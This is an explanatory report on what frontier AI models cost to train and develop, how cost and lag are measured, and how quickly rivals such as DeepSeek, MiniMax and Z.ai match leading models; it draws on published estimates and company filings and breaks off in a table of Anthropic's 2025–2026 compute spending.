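# What frontier AI models cost, how long they take to build, and how fast rivals match them

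## What counts as cost, development time and catch-up lag

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable at a given date. The best-known are language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and other data to write, answer questions, produce computer code and operate software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading ones. Developing one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Other developers, many of them Chinese, use less computing power and reach the leaders' earlier scores after some delay. Researchers disagree about how long that delay is and whether it is shrinking, partly because they differ over the evidence and partly because people use "cost", "development time" and "catching up" to mean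 different quantities.

The delay matters to investors because a developer has to earn back its spending before customers can get the same ability elsewhere for less. Epoch AI argued in *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that a small lead makes it hard to keep a market advantage at any fixed level of ability, so companies have to keep building better models or compete on other services. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe the fear that if freely downloadable models stay close enough to the leaders at a fraction of the price, models will become a commodity and the leaders' profit margins will suffer badly.

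A longer lead also gives a company more time for safety work. A company nine months ahead of its rivals can spend two months on extra tests and still release first, but a three-week lead is too short for that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can push companies to put speed before risk management.

Catch-up lag also applies to dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect these to appear first at the developers with the largest computing budgets and to reach everyone else later. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can secure infrastructure or stockpile protective equipment. Restricting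 access to a new model lengthens the buffer but, as an article in Lawfare points out, also delays the model's benefits.

Investors and defenders are not asking about quite the same delay. An attacker who needs one particular ability does not care how far the frontier has since moved, whereas an investor cares a great deal. Pilz and colleagues show with a simple model how an old ability can become cheap while the leader stays ahead. Write *p* for a model's performance and *i* for the money that a developer spends on computing to train it. At date *t*,

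*p* = *f*ₜ(*i*),

where the function *f*ₜ rises over time because chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient. Hold *p* fixed, and the necessary spending falls, so more developers can afford that level (the "access effect"). Hold *i* fixed, and performance rises for everyone, including the leader (the "performance effect"). A cheap copy of last year's best model therefore does not by itself close the distance to this year's. The exception is a task with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where the leader has almost nothing left to gain and followers draw level.

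### How developers build a language model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. They start at random values, and training adjusts them step by step to improve the model's outputs.

Before the main training run, researchers train smaller models to find out which changes in design, data or procedure help, and whether the gains hold at a larger scale. Other staff collect text, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form a model can learn from.

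In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers measure the amount of computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not good at following instructions.

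Post-training supplies that aptitude. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, and penalises others. Reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer, need a lot of reinforcement learning. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is cheaper.

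Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then turn the model into a product by adding other components, such as a chat window, content filters and web access. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the product OpenAI built around it. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service or through partners, while anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the parameters. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the stricter term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Running a finished model to answer users is called inference, and it uses computing power for as long as people use the model.

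### Cost

A headline figure for what a model cost may refer to any of these sums:

- The final training run: the computation that produces the released model, pretraining and post-training together, without the earlier experiments and abandoned models.
- R&D compute: all the computing that goes into developing models. It includes the final runs, but also experiments, models that the company never releases, and synthetic data, meaning training material that other programs generate.
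- The whole company's spending, which adds salaries, data purchases, marketing and inference.

Even the narrowest measure of cost depends on an accounting convention. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) divides a run's FLOP by the chips' actual processing speed to get chip-hours, then multiplies by an hourly rental price. A company that owns its chips might instead count the amortized cost, which is the share of the hardware's purchase price that the run uses up. The two methods can give different costs for the same run.

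Much larger errors come from comparing one kind of cost with another. In an invented example, a leader spends $1 billion on R&D compute, including $200 million on the final run, and a follower then trains a similar model in a final run that costs $40 million. The follower looks 25 times cheaper if its final run is compared with the leader's full $1 billion, but five times cheaper if the two final runs are compared. Even the second comparison leaves out whatever the follower spent on experiments.

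The distinction matters because it affects how cheaply a rival can imitate a model. Final training runs take only a minority of R&D compute at the companies that Denain and Wu examined. They reason that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival that learns this from the leader could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. How much of the exploration a rival can skip is an empirical question.

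### Development time

The training run is the shortest duration people quote and the easiest to define. It lasts from when the chips start training the model until they stop, weeks or months later.

Between the end of training and release, the developer tests the model, fixes faults, builds the product and chooses when to launch. A developer that announces it has "finished training" may mean only pretraining, in which case the months before release also include post-training.

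The period from the first research to the product is the longest, and its start is the hardest to identify because stages overlap and experiments for one model often help with the next. Anyone measuring it has to choose a starting point, such as a first prototype or a published method, and that choice can change the result by years.

The length of a training run sets a minimum time for some kinds of imitation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives an example that assumes a three-month run. A rival that understood a leader's new method on the day of release would still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. This minimum doesn't apply if the rival was already working on the same idea.

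### Replication

Most studies of catching up consider a model replicated when a rival equals its benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark covers only a narrow range of skills, so analysts often combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models on a single scale by fitting a statistical model to their scores on many benchmarks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes its own combined indices, in several versions that are not interchangeable.

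Replicating a leader's method is different from matching its scores. A team that works out how a leader trained its reasoning model, and trains a small one the same way, has replicated the method without coming near the leader's scores. Distillation can raise a follower's scores while teaching the follower little about how the stronger model was built. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has not replicated anything, but gets the model's abilities immediately and for almost no money. That access may be all that matters to a defender worried about misuse.

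Equal usefulness in real work is the hardest standard to meet and to measure. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores may not reflect it. Benchmark designers often aim to measure progress over earlier models, not to compare models with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically for the test. Epoch therefore began grading models on its own staff's tasks, by the standard it applies to people. Both of the models leading the ECI missed that standard when tested for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

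Each kind of replication has its own lag. A follower might match a leader's benchmark scores in a few months but take much longer to offer customers the same value.

### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

Even after the measure is settled, there are two ways to count the lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leaders first reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level.

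Suppose a leader and a follower are scored on a scale where higher is better. The leader reaches 50 points on 1 January 2025 and 60 on 1 July. The follower reaches 50 on 1 July 2025 and 60 on 1 January 2026. On 1 July 2025, the follower has the score the leader had six months earlier, and it will take another six months to reach the leader's current score. The two lags are equal because both developers gain ten points every half-year.

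Now let the leader speed up after January and arrive at 70 by 1 July, while the follower goes on as before.

| | Leader, 1 January 2025 | Leader, 1 July 2025 | Follower, 1 July 2025 | Follower reaches leader's July score | Backward-looking lag on 1 July 2025 | Forward-looking lag on 1 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pace | 50 | 60 | 50 | 1 January 2026 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Leader speeds up | 50 | 70 | 50 | 1 July 2026 | 6 months | 12 months |

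The backward-looking lag has not moved at all, although the leader has doubled its pace. When both climb steadily, the arithmetic is simple:

backward-looking lag = score gap ÷ leader's recent pace

forward-looking lag = score gap ÷ follower's future pace

In the second case the gap is 20 points. The leader covered that distance in six months, and the follower will need twelve. The backward-looking lag grows later. On 1 January 2026 the follower reaches 60, which the leader passed around 1 April 2025, so the lag is nine months. By 1 July 2026 it is twelve months. An analyst who relied only on the backward-looking lag would not have seen the full effect of the leader's acceleration for a year.

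The backward-looking lag needs no forecast, while the forward-looking lag needs one until the follower catches up. In the example, twelve months will prove too long if the follower also speeds up. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that "the gap" usually means the backward-looking lag, because a forecast rests on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research. Yet investors and defenders mostly want to know the forward-looking lag.

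Developers release models every few weeks or months, so scores rise in steps, and a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. If the leader releases a 50-point model on 1 January and a 60-point model on 1 July, and the follower releases a 55-point model on 1 October, the lag is nine months measured from the leader's first model and three months measured from its second. scaling01 reports both ends of such a range and also fits trend lines to each side's scores. In this example, the leader's trend line would reach 55 points around 1 April, giving a lag of six months. Trend lines reduce the effect of release timing, but they can hide a sudden change of pace, and the estimate depends on the type of curve the analyst chooses to fit.

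All these calculations need dates, and outsiders can usually observe only release dates. Raschka (2026), for instance, uses them in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to count how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Companies seldom disclose when they finished a model, and they sometimes delay its release. Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release on 7 April. scaling01 used the release date because it could not establish that staff had the same version that was later released, or find comparable dates for other models.

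The lag between completion dates equals the lag between release dates, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. Release dates therefore understate the lag when the leader waits longer than the follower. If the leader waits three months and the follower one, a six-month lag between releases means an eight-month lag between completions. If both wait equally long, the two lags are equal.

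## Estimates of what a single training run costs

AI companies seldom publish the cost of a final training run, so most quoted figures are outsiders' estimates. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues produced the most detailed set in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). They looked for models released from October 2015 to the end of 2023 whose training runs were among the ten largest at the time. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), their summary of the paper's first version, counts 45 such models, and the revised paper has 41. Some of them play games or make images and are not language models.

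They also collected 142 prices for AI chips, 52 for buying and 90 for renting. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for its own use and rents out but does not sell. They then used the prices to estimate training costs in three ways.

### Three ways to price a run

Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortized cost, which they calculate from how fast chips lose value with age. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips it acquired a year earlier.

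1. Find the purchase cost per chip. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by 1.66 adds the rest of the server, and multiplying by 1.23 adds the network that connects the servers, for a total of about $30,600.
2. Reduce that cost for age. The method assumes that old hardware loses value as fast as new hardware improves on price, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year:

   value at start = purchase cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since purchase)

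   After one year a chip keeps 72% of its value, here about $22,200.
3. Charge the run for its share of the next year's loss:

   amortized cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. Each chip works 2,400 hours and loses about $1,960 in value. Electricity adds a further cost, equal to the product of the chip-hours, the hardware's rated power, the share of that power it actually draws, an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the price per kilowatt-hour.

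The company would pay $306 million for its hardware, but only about $20 million of that, plus electricity, would count toward the cost of the run. The gap is similar for real models. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to acquire, while the run itself cost $40 million in amortized hardware and energy. The smaller sum is the better guide to what the model cost, since the chips remain available for other work. A newcomer without chips has to either raise the larger sum to buy them or rent them.

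Renting is the basis of the second method, which is much simpler:

rental cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

Choosing a price is difficult because cloud companies negotiate, and the quotes Cottier and colleagues requested were sometimes far below the public rates. They therefore used the discounted price for a three-year commitment, even for developers that might have committed for less time. The resulting estimates were still, on average, about twice the amortized costs. In the A100 example, the amortized cost is about 82 cents per chip-hour, and a cloud company has to charge more than that to cover its buildings, its staff and a profit.

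Both methods estimate the cost of only the final run. The third also includes experiments, failed attempts and staff. It needs far more information, so Cottier and colleagues applied it to just four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, which was Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3.

They multiplied the computing used in the final run by a factor they estimated at between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this factor is thin. OPT's developers estimated that their total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run, and the makers of BLOOM, another open model, spent about 63% of their computing on smaller versions. The median looks low compared with the company accounts that Denain and Wu examined, although those accounts cover whole research programmes.

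Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs by multiplying the number of contributors listed on each model's paper by the fraction of working time each person probably gave (a median of 20% for most models), by annual pay (a median of $330,000, including equity) and by the length of the project. On this basis, hardware made up 47–64% of the development cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19–33%.

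The cost of a final run alone excludes salaries, so it splits differently. Across the sample, AI chips accounted for 44% of the amortized cost, the rest of the servers for 29%, networking for 17% and electricity for 9%.

### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Which of these two models looks more expensive depends on the method. The rental figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024*, which used the same research.

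| What the estimate covers | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortized hardware and energy | $40 million | $30 million |
| Final run, cloud rental | $78 million | $191 million |
| Whole development, with staff | roughly $140–190 million | roughly $130 million |

The last row is a reconstruction from the published shares. GPT-4's hardware cost $90 million over its whole development, and dividing that by 47–64% gives the range. For Gemini Ultra, multiplying the $30 million by the median factor of 2.2 gives $66 million for computing. Staff made up 49% of the total, so computing was about half.

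GPT-4's rental estimate is about twice its amortized one, which is typical of the sample. Gemini Ultra's is six times as high because Google trained it on its own chips, called TPUs. Nobody outside Google knows what a TPU costs to make, so Cottier and colleagues used about $5,000 per chip, a figure between a low estimate based on manufacturing costs and a high one based on the prices of comparable GPUs. The rental method instead uses the price an outside customer would pay for Google's cloud. Gemini Ultra took more than twice as much computation as GPT-4 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP against 2.1 × 10²⁵, in Epoch AI's database), so it is much more expensive than GPT-4 at customer prices, though slightly cheaper at Google's own estimated costs.

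Staff costs partly offset Google's advantage. Gemini's paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4's. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the largest group of Gemini contributors spent a median of about 1% of a full-time job on the model, but they still suspect that their estimate of Google's staff cost is too high.

The researchers say the true amortized cost of a model could be 0.3 to 4 times their estimate if it was trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times if it was trained on TPUs. Gemini Ultra's final run might have cost anywhere from $6 million to $150 million. The researchers could check their estimates against very few models. One was OPT-175B, for which Meta's training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $700,000. The estimates also leave out the cost of the data centre building and of buying training data.

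### Turning FLOP into dollars

All of these methods need the number of chip-hours, which developers often keep to themselves. Analysts can work it out from the amount of computation, if they know or can guess that. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

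Take a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the size of GPT-4's, on Nvidia H800 chips. Their peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilization, one chip gets through about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so the run takes 11.2 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it costs $22.5 million. Denain and Wu treat anything from 15% to 35% as plausible for pretraining, and anything from $1.50 to $3 as a plausible price:

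| Utilization | Chip-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18.7 million | $28 million | $37 million | $56 million |
| 25% | 11.2 million | $17 million | $22 million | $34 million |
| 35% | 8.0 million | $12 million | $16 million | $24 million |

The highest cost in the table is nearly five times the lowest, for the same computation. All the figures also depend on the analyst having the correct FLOP count.

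Reinforcement learning raises the cost per FLOP, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them, and generating text uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. At 10% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the same 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $56 million. As developers put more of their computing into reasoning models, a FLOP count alone becomes a poorer guide to cost.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

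DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is an unusually good test case because it published its chip-hours. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an open-weight model that matched leading closed models such as GPT-4o on a range of benchmarks. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a chip with the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. The company estimated the cost by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It later did the same for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3's base model.

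| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creation of example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Reasoning stage total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

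The reported GPU-hours are believable. By a common rule, pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, a token being a fragment of text. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters at a time, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that averages 35% of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. This rate is good but plausible, especially as DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format.

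*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Its formulas predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is within about 10% of DeepSeek's figure. The predicted cost is $2.9 million, about half of what DeepSeek reported. Most of the difference comes from a lower price per GPU-hour, about $1.16 instead of $2, and the rest comes from the smaller number of hours.

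So the $5.6 million is a fair price for what it covers, but it covers little. DeepSeek's researchers state in the same paragraph that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see how much it contributes.) That is a large exclusion for V3, because two of its main money-saving features came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, where the company had already tested them. V3 also learned some of its reasoning by distillation from a model in the R1 series, and the table of costs has no entry for training that model. The figure also excludes salaries.

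A fair comparison of V3 with an American model therefore uses the same kind of cost for both. GPT-4's final run cost $78 million at rental prices, 14 times as much as V3's. Comparing V3's $5.6 million with the $800 million for GPT-4's hardware would inflate the ratio to more than 140. The 14-fold difference reflects the passage of time as well as DeepSeek's skill. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance was falling about 13-fold a year in that period.

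The $294,000 figure for R1 is even easier to misread. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and investors dumped technology shares, but the company gave no training cost until a version of the paper appeared in *Nature* that September. CTV News reported the figure alongside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about building foundation models, while DeepSeek's figure covered about ten days of extra training on an existing model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. Using the unrounded base cost, the combined total is $5.87 million. That total also excludes earlier experiments. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team first tried its methods on a smaller model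 with 30 billion parameters, using A100 chips, and scaled up once the results looked promising.

Other developers have also done final runs at about this price. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects several disclosures. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, its 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. The Chinese company MiniMax spent $530,000 on three weeks of reinforcement learning for its M1 model, using 512 H800s. Olmo 3.1, a fully open 32-billion-parameter model, cost about $2.75 million.

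*Olmo 3* (2025) argues that a single dollar figure, such as DeepSeek's $5.576 million, is a poor way to report what training a model takes. It gives the elapsed time instead, including work that a count of pretraining hours would miss. To choose the learning rate for an early stage of post-training, Olmo's developers ran four versions side by side for 36 hours on 256 GPUs each. That used nearly 37,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $74,000 at DeepSeek's price. A similar comparison for another stage needed only about 18 hours of running time but took several days because the computing cluster was unstable.

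### Growth and the billion-dollar forecast

A single estimate may be off by a factor of three or more, but the growth rate is more reliable because it doesn't change if every model's cost is wrong by the same factor. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. When they used rental prices instead, the factor was 2.5. Leaving out models trained on TPUs, whose costs are the least certain, raised the rate to about 3 times a year.

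Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts cost growth higher, at 3.5 times a year. Over three years, costs would multiply by about 14 at 2.4 times a year and by about 43 at 3.5 times a year.

The two rates probably differ because they describe different groups of models. The 2.4 rate covers every kind of AI in the sample from 2016 to 2023. The trends page is mainly about frontier language models, whose training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Since 2023, the AI chip performance that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year. If computation grows fivefold and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending has to grow by a factor of 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4. This is close to 3.5, which suggests that the newer rate was calculated this way. The newer rate does not show that Cottier and colleagues were wrong about their own sample, and Epoch AI still prints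 the 2.4 rate above its table of individual training costs.

The most expensive run in that table is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at $500 million in 2023 dollars. GPT-4 is listed at $40 million, so the record cost rose 12.5-fold in 28 months, or about threefold a year. This rate falls between the two published rates.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. Its analysts first estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about Grok 3 and how far xAI had scaled up. They then calculated the cost in two ways, from rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour and from depreciation plus electricity, and got the same figure. Both calculations use the same count of hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that count. The count depends on public statements from xAI that Epoch describes as often vague.

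The FLOP formula gives another reason for caution. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to average 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, well above the range that Denain and Wu assume for H800s. Faster 8-bit arithmetic, or the H100's better memory and connections, might explain the higher rate. But if the chips averaged 35%, training would have taken about 400 million chip-hours and cost $800 million.

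This matters for the best-known prediction in the 2024 paper, that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The prediction came from multiplying a cost of $40 million in March 2023 by 2.4 a year for 3.8 years, which gives $1.1 billion. The confidence interval on the growth rate alone gives a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion.

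With a month to go, no training run on the public record has cost a billion dollars. Epoch AI still describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts the highest cost in Epoch's database month by month, and as of July 2026 it had risen only about tenfold since GPT-4.

A training run has probably now cost more than $1 billion, as forecast, but nobody outside the companies can identify the model. Epoch's cost table has no entry after Grok 4, in the summer of 2025, so it doesn't show whether a later model cost more. Grok 4 cost more than the earlier trend implied, since growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4 would have put the record at only about $300 million by then. If costs had kept growing from Grok 4 at either published rate, the record would have passed $1 billion in the first half of 2026. Money is not an obvious obstacle either. Anthropic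 spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a billion-dollar run would have been about a tenth of that quarter's spending.

Industry executives expected this sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. In a later interview reported by Marketing AI Institute, he guessed that runs already cost around $1 billion, would cost a few billion in 2025 and might exceed $10 billion in 2026.

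The evidence for 2024 does not support that timetable. Denain and Wu cite an estimate that all the final runs behind OpenAI's released models that year cost about $500 million together. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and Willison (2025) reproduced Mollick's correction. Anthropic did not consider Sonnet 3.7 a very large model and said that future models would be much bigger. Amodei may also have been counting more than the final run.

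In August 2026 Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, put the cost of training a frontier model at $3–5 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. If training costs grew 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's, they would reach about $3 billion by the end of 2026, so the lower end of his range is conceivable for a final run alone. But Patel gave no method, and his figure could just as easily include earlier experiments.

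## What company accounts show about total development spending

Outsiders can estimate the cost of a final training run, but they rarely know what else the developer spent. Some companies have recently had to publish detailed accounts to sell shares to the public. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Anthropic filed for a US listing in October.

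### The share that goes to final runs

Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' R&D compute spending from their listing documents and estimated how much of it went to final training runs. They compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
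| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For every dollar that went to final runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research computing, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. OpenAI's budget was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's.

Denain and Wu converted each Chinese model's FLOP to dollars. Because a company pays for a model's computing months before release, they compared each company's releases over a year with its spending over the year that began one quarter earlier. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with releases from October 2024 to September 2025. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they counted the base model's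 training only once.

One quarter is a rough allowance. Some experiments happen long before release, so part of the money spent in each period paid for models that came out later. In a fast-growing company, this makes final runs look like a smaller share of a model's cost than they are. Suppose a developer spends $400 million on experiments in 2024 for a model whose final run costs $100 million in 2025, and the next model costs four times as much at each stage. The final run is 20% of the first model's cost, but only 6% of the company's 2025 spending, because the company also spends $1.6 billion that year on experiments for the next model.

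### How uncertain the shares are

Denain and Wu repeated their calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing new values for chip utilization, rental price and any FLOP count that a developer had not disclosed precisely. In each repetition, they used the same price for every model and drew utilization jointly across models, because they think both depend mostly on market conditions at the time. This widens the final range, since an error in the price shifts the costs of all the models in the same direction and can't cancel out. The study gives inconsistent utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, with 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that stage of training more expensive.

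MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, a video generator called Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost $18 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $51 million, so it could account for 4% to 36% of MiniMax's R&D compute. They consider their estimate reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training their most commercially important models.

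Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's R&D compute that went to final runs falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. But 12.2% is too low, because the calculation excludes Hailuo's final runs while still counting its experiments in total R&D compute. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute matched its share of revenue, the figure for MiniMax's other models would be about 18%.

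Even on the extreme assumption that Hailuo 02's final training run cost $51 million, final runs would have taken less than half of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. Including about $17 million for models outside the Hailuo family, their share would have been 48%.

Z.ai's figure for R&D compute includes only the fees it paid to outside computing services, although it also owns and leases some equipment. Including any research done on that equipment would raise the total and push the share spent on final runs below 12.3%.

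These are shares of spending, not computation. Chips used for experiments are often idle between jobs or occupied by failed ones, while engineers try to keep chips busy throughout a final run. If OpenAI's final runs performed twice as many operations per dollar as its other research, they would account for about 17.5% of its R&D computation instead of 9.6%.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

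A leader has many plausible ideas to try and does not know which will work at scale. A follower can read the leader's publications, hear rumours, study how the leader's model behaves or train on its outputs. Merely knowing that something is possible helps the follower decide where to concentrate. If this information saves a lot of experimentation, final training runs should take a larger share of a follower's R&D compute than of a leader's.

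MiniMax fits this prediction, and it had a way to learn from a leader. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for distillation, more than DeepSeek or the Chinese developer Moonshot did. Z.ai does not fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which is slight evidence that Z.ai used distillation too. Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model could have learned this from AI-generated text on the web.

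Three companies are too few, and their error ranges too wide, to settle the question, as Denain and Wu acknowledge. Even with more companies, a low share could mean either that a company does many experiments or that its budget is growing quickly, as in the example above. OpenAI could therefore have a lower share than MiniMax even if MiniMax had learned nothing from OpenAI.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI concludes more firmly from the same figures that learning from others has not removed the need to experiment. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. This is good evidence against the idea that a follower only has to pay for the final run. But we can't tell how many experiments the two companies avoided, because nobody knows what they would have spent without the leaders' example.

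Outside final training runs, MiniMax spent about $109 million on R&D compute and Z.ai about $189 million, compared with OpenAI's $4.5 billion. These figures are consistent with large savings from imitation, but MiniMax and Z.ai were also training much smaller models, which explains some of the difference. A better test would compare what a leader and a follower each spent to reach the same level of ability.

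### Anthropic's accounts

Epoch AI also compiled a breakdown of Anthropic's spending in 2025, mostly from reports in the news outlet The Information. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models. In December it projected revenue of $4.5 billion for the year and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, which implies total expenses of $9.7 billion. Training was therefore about 42% of the total. The training figure covers the whole year's training, not the development of one model.

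Computing's share of spending rises further when the computing that serves customers is included. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more on computing than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. All three companies had expenses two to three times their revenue.

Much better evidence came on 26 October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before offering shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. An amended filing a week later added the third quarter. Sacra, a research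 firm that covers private companies, puts that quarter's expense at $9.863 billion, more than the total for the first half of the year.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.68 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 (estimate) | $2.8 billion | $1.9 billion | about $0.70 |
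| First quarter of 2026 | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.40 |
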